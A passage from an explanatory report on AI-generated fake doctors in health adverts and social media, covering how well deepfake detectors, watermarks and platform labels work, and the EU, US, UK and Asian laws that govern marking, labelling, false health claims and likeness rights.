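This arithmetic favors fact-checkers because they usually test accounts that already look suspicious. In *Paco, Sofía and Eduardo don't exist* (2026), VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking team of Spain's public broadcaster, examined an Instagram account called Sofía Salud en Casa. The account had more than 240,000 followers, recommended putting onion slices on the soles of the feet to remove toxins, and sold a book of remedies for €12.99. SynthID and two commercial detectors, Hive and TruthScan, all indicated that its material was generated.

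The watermark is the strongest part of this evidence. Hive and TruthScan may look for similar features and so could make the same mistake, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. None of the account's videos included a disclosure that AI had made them. Meta removed Sofía's account and a similar one after RTVE asked about them. But it kept the account of Paco del Campo, an invented grandfather with over a million followers, although the same tools had identified his videos as generated. Meta said his account didn't break its rules.

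Maldita.es used SynthID in the same way on a Facebook video in which a "Dr Alejandro Gómez" claims that four fruits starve cancer cells. Gemini found the watermark. The watermark doesn't show whether the claim is true or whether such a doctor exists, though Maldita.es found no evidence that he does.

### How detectors cope with new generators and shared clips

Current detectors often do far worse than the 95% in the example. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated video higher than a randomly chosen real one. A detector that guesses at random would have an AUC of 50%.

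Some detectors get excellent results in laboratory tests. The detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) had an average AUC of 97.4% on one collection of videos, and 97.1% after ordinary video compression. On a second collection, its AUC stayed above 92% even at the strongest compression tested. But the generated videos in the first collection came from models such as CogVideoX and Veo 2, which are much older than the ones people use now.

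The way researchers prepare a test can also make detectors look better than they are. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) notes that real and generated material often comes in different compression formats, so a detector can score well by recognising the format. The researchers convert all their videos to one format to prevent this.

For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, public-health emergencies and similar events, then gave the first frame of each to nine newer generators, including Seedance 2.0 and Kling. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6% on earlier public tests, but only 43.9% to 57.3% on the new clips.

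Liang and colleagues also tested multimodal language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to recognise generated video. On average, these models caught 46.0% of the generated clips, but only 1.4% after a simulation of sharing on social media.

Liu, Luan and colleagues reported similar difficulties in *Reality Perception Gap* (November 2026). They tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them generated or altered with models such as Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX-2. They first put every video through one to twenty rounds of simulated reposting. The table shows three of the better detectors at their normal settings. The last two columns are calculated from these detectors' results using the formula above.

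| Detector | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | Alarms right if 2% are fake | Alarms right if 42% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 73.9% | 43.9% | 3% | 55% |
| Skyra-RL | 27.5% | 2.5% | 18% | 89% |
| WaveRep | 11.9% | 0.5% | 33% | 95% |

WaveRep's flags are about as reliable as the imaginary detector's, but it misses 88% of the fakes. D3 catches most of the fakes but also flags nearly half of all real videos. When Liu and colleagues set every detector to flag only 1% of real videos, WaveRep caught the most fakes, 14%.

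WaveRep had an AUC of 93% on the same videos before reposting, so it could handle the new generators fairly well. Its AUC fell almost to chance within five rounds of reposting, while D3's stayed near 69% throughout. The test is harsh because 60% of the videos went through at least five rounds. A clip posted only once would probably be easier to detect, but a platform can't assume that a video hasn't been posted before.

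Detectors can also mistake real videos for generated ones because of ordinary filming problems. D3's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher for real videos with effects such as grain from poor light or an autofocus that keeps readjusting than for other real videos. A nurse filming a demonstration on a phone in a dim ward could easily produce both effects.

Neither of these tests focused on doctors talking to a camera, and Liu and colleagues left out sound, which could help detect cloned doctors. When Science Feedback ran Hive on TikTok videos that impersonated real surgeons, the tool generally rated the speech as likely to be AI-generated. But the fact-checkers tested only a handful of videos that they already suspected, so the results are weak evidence of how often Hive would be right on ordinary ones.

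### Do platforms read the marks and show labels?

Most platforms rely more on watermarks and metadata than on detectors. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for watermarks or metadata from the tool that made a post. Researchers can test this by uploading generated files and checking which ones get a label.

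Indicator was the first to test whether platforms label AI content. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test with more than 200 files in March 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools in September and checked them after 24 hours.

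| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

Labelling has probably improved, but the two audits used different tools, and the second was small. In September, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, including 20 of the 32 videos.

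Most of the uploads that the platforms failed to label had a machine-readable mark. Only the two files from one tool, Luma, had none. Excluding those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. They labelled all seven uploads from Gemini, which carried a C2PA record, other metadata and a SynthID watermark. They labelled only one of the seven from Kling, which carried just unsigned metadata and a visible logo.

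Platforms also look for marks in different places. In the March audit, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. According to IPTC, the press-industry body that maintains the metadata standard Meta used, those three platforms were not checking the relevant field.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could and looked for the original marks. Most were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could still find. This suggests that watermarks work better than metadata for videos that move between platforms. Only TikTok consistently added its own record to the files. If a patient saves a labelled video from another platform and sends it to a relative, the relative may see no sign that it was generated.

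Test uploads are an easy case because the researchers don't remove or alter the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for subjects where deception could do serious harm, such as wars and elections, and examined 400 of the posts they found. They identified 43 (11%) as deepfakes, which they define as realistic generated or altered pictures or videos that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of these had a platform label. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing deepfakes.

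An earlier check of political videos had a similar result. Maldita.es' *European politician crushes Spanish politician in the European Parliament* (2025) examined 51 YouTube videos about an invented clash between the Italian prime minister and a former Spanish prime minister. The videos appeared to have synthetic narration, and many had AI-generated images. Only 25 carried YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label. In another set, only three of nine videos carried the label.

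YouTube began labelling AI videos automatically in May 2026, whether or not their makers disclose the use of AI. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, a label does not affect how widely YouTube recommends a video or whether it earns money. 60+ Health, one of the channels Maldita.es found, carries the label "Created with AI" and features an invented Dr Stevens who gives health advice. The label is correct, but viewers can't tell from it that Dr Stevens doesn't exist, because an honest clinic's avatar video could get the same label.

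Viewers also have to open the description to see some AI labels. In a larger collection of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible without this step.

Wrong labels are harder to study because nobody knows how many there are. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their own work is labelled as AI. YouTube now lets creators remove a label that its internal detector added, though not one based on more reliable signals. This is a reasonable compromise given how often detectors are wrong, but it lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

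### Why open weights limit marking at the source

Google can put a SynthID watermark in every Gemini Omni video because it runs both the generator and the watermark encoder on its own servers. The encoder adds the watermark after the video is generated, so one system works with many generators, but a generator can also produce videos without the watermark.

The maker of an open-weight model such as MiniMax H3 can mark clips made in its own app. But as with other safeguards, it can't require people who run downloaded copies to add the mark.

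Liu and colleagues suggest building the watermark into the generation process so that a model can't produce coherent frames without it. They haven't tested this, and it would help only with future models.

Young and colleagues therefore see detectors as the main defence when people misuse open models. The detectors' weak results in Liu and colleagues' test are discouraging, because Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX-2 are all open-weight models. People may still have some advantage with clips from open models. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 68.6% of these clips as generated, compared with 52.9% from closed models and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0. That gap may not last as open models improve.

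### Signing the genuine videos instead

Hospitals can sign their own videos, even though they can't make sellers mark fake ones. EBU (2025) describes guaranteeing the origin of material from trusted sources as a complement to detecting fakes. Young and colleagues argue that a signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection when someone claims that a real recording is fake. Such protection matters to doctors too, because viewers who have seen many generated clips become more suspicious of real ones.

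Suppose UZ Gent, the Belgian hospital whose doctors appeared in fake adverts, wanted to sign its videos. It would need a signing certificate and software that signs every finished video. Each video on its website would have a badge that opens the record. C2PA recommends a plain explanation beside the badge, because most people don't know what it means. The hospital could also sign its avatar videos. The record would identify the presenter as AI-generated, and the signature would show that the hospital had published the video.

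No hospital or health agency appears to have published a trial of signed records showing where a video came from. The closest of C2PA's public examples is the US Department of Defense, which displays signed records on its media site. YouTube has shown the note "Captured with a camera" on some videos with suitable records since October 2024, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). These examples show that an organisation can publish such records, but not that patients would look at them or be fooled by fewer fakes.

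The biggest difficulty is that patients mostly see cloned doctors on social media, not on a hospital's website. A fake advert won't carry the hospital's signature, but the patient has to notice that it is missing. If the platform has removed the signature from the hospital's genuine video, patients who have been told to distrust anything unsigned would reject good advice.

C2PA's solution is to combine the record with a watermark and a fingerprint, a code calculated from the content that stays similar after small changes. The hospital stores the fingerprint and can use it to match a copy found elsewhere with the original record. Fingerprints sometimes match the wrong video, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person check each match. A hospital's press office could check matches for the few videos that patients ask about, even if a platform could not do so for billions.

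The hospital could start a trial by posting 50 signed videos on each platform, downloading them again and counting how many still had a readable record. It would then show patients a mixture of genuine videos and harmless cloned ones made with the doctors' consent. Some patients would have the signed records, some a simple web page listing every official video, and the rest neither. The hospital should count the clones that patients believe and the genuine videos they reject. If the web page works as well as the signatures, the hospital could use it instead at a much lower cost.

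## What do the law and platform rules require, and are they enforced?

Hospitals must sometimes label their videos, although signing them is optional. European Union (EU) rules on marking and labelling generated video began to apply on 2 August 2026. Other laws that affect fake doctors cover what an advert promises, whose face it uses, or what a platform does after a complaint. So far, regulators seem to have used older rules on misleading adverts more than the new rules on AI.

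### Marks and labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider, meaning a company that offers a generator under its own name, to make sure the output carries a machine-readable mark. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses a generator professionally, must tell viewers if a video is a deepfake. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how officials interpret these duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

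The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, gave providers with generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add the marks, but it gave deployers no extra time for visible labels. Kling 4.0 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash came out in the autumn, so in the EU they needed marks from the start. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested platforms in September, when older generators still had time to comply, so the two unmarked files they found from Luma were not necessarily a breach.

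Article 50's marking duty still applies to generators with open weights, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover that article. An organisation that retrains a generator and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, so a hospital that fine-tuned MiniMax H3 and ran it under the hospital's name could have to add the marks.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons", objects or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A literal reading might exclude Dr. Valentine, who doesn't resemble any particular person. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and explicitly includes realistic AI-generated personas. This interpretation fits the law's aim of preventing deception, but a seller could challenge it in court.

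Cartoons can fall outside the labelling duty. The Commission lists a cheese advert with talking mice as an example of a video that needs no label. By the same logic, the lemon in a white coat that once gave health advice on Instagram would need no label, but the doctor who replaced it would, even though the lemon's advice could be just as dangerous.

An honest purpose doesn't stop a video from counting as a deepfake. The Commission counts an avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as one, so a hospital's avatar of one of its surgeons almost certainly is too, even if every word is correct. A video of a real nurse in front of an AI-generated animation of a heart probably isn't one, because the Commission exempts a similar scene with a television presenter and animated glaciers.

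Viewers must be able to notice the label without opening a menu or using special software. A label at the beginning isn't enough if people are likely to start watching partway through. A hospital can use a platform's labelling tool unless the tool puts the label only in the video's description. Deepfakes made before 2 August don't need a label, so many of the fake doctors already online are exempt.

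AI-written text about public health needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A deepfake needs a label even after expert review. A hospital could therefore publish a reviewed AI-written leaflet without a label if it took editorial responsibility, but would have to label an avatar reading the same words.

In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for companies (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Commission has since accepted the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Following the code can also reduce a fine.

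China gives platforms a larger role. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and a record in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for that record and add a notice for viewers, which can mark a video as only suspected of being AI-generated.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to label its output, but not people who merely post it. The government promised at least a year without fines. In December 2025 it also announced a plan to require labels on AI adverts. India amended its platform rules in February 2026. Large platforms there must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label synthetic posts. They must also obey official removal orders within three hours, down from 36.

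### New York's law on synthetic performers

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers only adverts. Since 9 June 2026, a business that creates an advert must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" it knows the advert contains. As Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out, this duty applies whether or not the advert is misleading. That should make cases easier to prove, because the state doesn't have to show that an advertised supplement doesn't work.

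However, this law defines a synthetic performer as one that viewers would not recognise as any identifiable real performer, so it covers an invented doctor but not a recognisable clone. It also exempts adverts in which AI only translates a human performer's speech, such as a filmed surgeon dubbed into Spanish.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. A seller who runs 200 adverts with the same invented doctor would owe $1,000 if the whole campaign is one violation, or $996,000 if every advert counts separately. The lower penalty is about twice the $480 it would cost to generate 200 half-minute clips with MiniMax H3.

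In *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, McDermott expects the attorney general or another state authority to enforce New York's law, because it gives viewers no express right to sue. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* reports that California is considering a similar bill. In *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, Hilfer (2026) warned in January that a presidential executive order had left it unclear whether federal law would override such state laws.

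### False claims were already illegal

Most fake-doctor adverts break older rules that don't mention AI. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against a company that called its prostate product "doctor-formulated". It decided that consumers would take the phrase alone as an endorsement by doctors, which UK rules forbid for medicines and for health claims about food.

The same restriction applies to supplements in the EU, where the regulation on health claims bans references to recommendations by individual doctors. Health claims also need official authorisation, and EU consumer law treats a false claim to cure an illness as unfair in all circumstances. A supplement advert in which a doctor recommends capsules for diabetes is therefore illegal whether the doctor is real, cloned or invented.

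Regulators may not need to establish that a video is AI-generated. Wiggin describes an ASA ruling on WiggyDog, a toy dog advertised with footage of what seemed to be real or AI-generated puppies. The ASA found the advert misleading either way, because the company had no evidence that its toy looked and behaved like a real dog. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* confirms that its advertising code applies however an advert is made, and that a convincing fake celebrity endorsement is likely to breach it.

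In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive adverts. Its rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, also bans testimonials from people who don't exist, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule covers consumers and celebrities, so it applies more clearly to an invented patient than to an invented doctor. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) reports that a vice-president of the National Advertising Division, which handles complaints under the industry's own rules, pointed out that an avatar can't have used a product or felt its benefits.

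The FTC's impersonation rule, adopted in 2024, covers people who pose as a business or government agency. It might apply to someone who uses a video of a cloned doctor claiming to speak for a named hospital. The FTC also proposed extending the rule to people who impersonate individuals, which would cover the use of cloned doctors more directly.

Advertising law generally applies only when something is for sale, so it may not cover an account that gives dangerous advice to build an audience. Article 50 could cover a fake doctor on such an account, since someone who runs it for profit is presumably using AI professionally. But once the video was labelled as AI-generated, the advice could stay online unless it broke another law or a platform's rules.

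### Rights over a face and voice

Rules on false claims protect customers more than the doctor whose face appears in the advert. In August 2026, fake videos showed Søren Brostrøm, the former head of the Danish Health Authority, promoting a medicine on a breakfast television programme. B.T.'s *Falske reklamer med Søren Brostrøm har ført til fejlmedicinering* (2026) reported that such adverts had led people to take the wrong medication. Brostrøm said he had never appeared in adverts for medicines or natural remedies.

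In 2025 Denmark's government proposed giving everyone a right to stop others from sharing realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body without consent. The right would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Under this proposal, Brostrøm could demand the removal of the videos because they imitate him, and would not need to prove anything about the medicine.

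Some existing laws offer similar protection. New York's civil rights law lets people sue if an advertiser uses their likeness or voice without written consent, and Tennessee strengthened its protection of voices in 2024 because of AI. EU data protection law also covers deepfakes of living, identifiable people. These rights don't help much against an invented doctor, because there may be no real person to complain.

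Recent laws have focused on sexual deepfakes. The European Union has banned AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026, but it did not add a similar ban for deepfakes of doctors. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover deepfakes of doctors selling vitamins.

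### What platforms must do

A platform that only hosts a video is not a deployer under the AI Act, so Article 50 doesn't require it to label the video. The European Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further by requiring platforms to let people report illegal content, and platforms can become liable if they know about such content and don't act quickly. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks. One measure they can use is to label deepfakes prominently, including fakes made without AI.

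The DSA does not require platforms to check every post in advance. But in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Russmedia that an online marketplace must check adverts containing sensitive personal data before publishing them. The case concerned an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It is unclear how far the ruling applies to cloned doctors, because a doctor's name and face do not always legally count as sensitive data.

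In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most claims about content that others provide, and New York's law on synthetic performers does not change that protection. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether it covers a person's likeness. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the newscaster Karen Hepp pursue a claim against Facebook over a dating advert that used her photograph. An appeals court on the west coast has read the exception more narrowly, so a doctor's chances of succeeding against a platform over a cloned likeness may depend on where the case is heard.

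YouTube, TikTok and Meta all require users to disclose realistic generated video in at least some circumstances, and YouTube has said it uses more prominent labels for sensitive subjects such as health. But disclosing that a video is generated doesn't establish that a "doctor" in it has a medical licence. In some countries, licensed professionals can apply for a YouTube panel that identifies them as a health source, but channels without this panel can still give medical advice.

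### Three videos under EU rules

The table applies these rules to three videos, all made after 2 August 2026 and shown in the EU.

| Who | Hospital's labelled avatar of its own doctor | Supplement advert with an invented doctor | Same advert with a cloned doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company providing the generator | Must mark the output | Must mark the output | Must mark the output |
| Person or agency making the video | Hospital must keep the label visible and have a legal basis for using the doctor's data | Must label it, on the Commission's interpretation | Must label it and comply with data protection and likeness laws |
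| Seller | None, unless the video promotes something | Must not make false cure claims or cite a doctor's recommendation | Same, and may be liable for using the doctor's likeness |
| Platform | No AI Act duty to add a label | Must handle reports of illegal content; the largest must also reduce serious risks | Same, and may receive a complaint from the real doctor |

The hospital's video is legal if the doctor has agreed and the label is clear. If the video promotes paid treatment, advertising rules also apply.

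The supplement adverts would still be illegal if they were labelled as AI-generated, because the cure claim would still be false. The seller may not have to add the label. According to the European Commission, a company that commissions an advert and leaves all decisions about AI to the agency is not a "deployer", the party responsible for labelling. The agency would have to label the video, but the seller would still be responsible for the claims about the supplement.

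Affiliate schemes make this division harder to apply. If an affiliate makes an advert with a cloned doctor without telling the supplement company, the affiliate is the deployer. The company may profit from the sales, but a regulator would have to connect it to the advert, which Full Fact couldn't do with Wellness Nest.

In New York, the seller would have to disclose that the invented doctor was synthetic if it knew this when it created the advert. The disclosure law wouldn't apply to the cloned doctor, but the real doctor could sue over the unauthorised use of his or her likeness. The hospital's video probably isn't an advert, so the law wouldn't require disclosure there.

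### Fines, rulings and removals

The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the limit, so a supplement seller with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000. The Act also covers sellers outside the EU who direct their videos at people there, but collecting a fine from an anonymous seller abroad would be difficult.

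National authorities will deal with most advertisers. The Commission's AI Office supervises some providers directly, particularly those that build a generator on their own general-purpose model. Under the amendments, the Office can inspect their offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. No fines appear to have been published yet under Article 50 or New York's law, but both have applied for only a few months.

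The UK has a much longer record of enforcement, though most of it doesn't involve AI. The ASA had 22,383 adverts changed or removed in 2025, and its software scanned nearly 60 million online adverts. The ASA can't fine companies, but CMS's *Wellness brands under scrutiny* notes that sellers making medicinal claims may also face investigation and criminal liability under medicines law.

Outright fraud is harder for the ASA to deal with because scammers don't cooperate. According to its *A year in scams*, the ASA received 2,589 reports of possible scam adverts in 2025 and sent 169 alerts to platforms, about one for every 15 reports. Several people may have reported the same advert, so this ratio isn't the share of scam adverts that led to an alert. Most of the scams with fake celebrities promoted cryptocurrencies or other investments, not medicines.

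Under the DSA, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about whether accounts were verified. Such a badge can also make a fake doctor more convincing. In October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding, which carries no penalty, that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content. Perumal had a similar problem with Meta's form in New Zealand.

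Platforms have removed many fake doctors under their own rules, but often only after journalists or politicians intervened. No penalty against Kilo, the Lithuanian app company, had been reported by late November.

### Would labels or platform liability help more?

Critics of compulsory labels argue that honest hospitals will comply and lose some trust, while fraudsters will ignore the rule. The experiments on disclosure give some support to the first part. One reply is that it is easier to prove that a label is missing than that a medical claim is false, and a missing label gives a platform a simple reason to remove a video. But the platform must first recognise that the video is generated, which current detectors often can't do.

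A label also doesn't tell viewers that a doctor is invented. Rules about who may claim to be a doctor address this more directly. Since January 2026, a California law has barred AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed human is giving their health advice. Chinese rules have required platforms since 2023 to verify the qualifications of accounts that publish medical information. Neither approach will stop videos in which an invented character who doesn't claim to be a doctor, such as a grandmother, recommends cinnamon instead of insulin.

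Doctors have also complained that it is hard to get fakes removed, as in Perumal's case and Pelley's report from Canada. Even removing an advert has little effect if the seller can upload another the same day.

Platforms reply that they can't judge the truth of billions of posts, and that strict liability would lead them to delete legitimate medical discussion. This objection is reasonable for ordinary posts but much weaker for adverts, which platforms are paid to show, as SmarterArticles points out in Perumal's case. A platform can check who is paying before an advert runs, although some fraudsters will use stolen identities.

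In the EU and the UK, platforms could reject many of these adverts without detecting AI. A supplement advert that makes a health claim and cites an individual doctor's recommendation breaks the rules even if the recommendation is genuine. Platforms could check an advert's words for that combination and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. This would miss some adverts, but it would work equally well on unwatermarked videos from open-weight models.

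### Guidance for hospitals and doctors

Professional guidance on AI mostly applies existing duties to new tools. In its principles, the American Medical Association calls for disclosure when AI affects patient care or access to it. The UK's General Medical Council expects doctors who advertise their services to publish facts that others can check, and not to exploit patients' lack of medical knowledge. These standards still apply to doctors who let a supplement company use an avatar of them, even if software generates the speech.

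Since January 2025, California has required clinics that use generative AI to communicate about a patient's health to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. The law makes an exception if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A personalised discharge video like those from ED-Explain might therefore not need a disclaimer in California if a doctor has reviewed it, but a similar video in the EU would still need a label.

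A hospital that makes avatars of its staff should also get their written consent, specifying the subjects, the languages and how long the avatars can be used. The agreement should say what happens when a doctor leaves or a treatment changes. Otherwise, a former surgeon's avatar could still be recommending an outdated operation years later, even if the video is correctly labeled as AI-generated.
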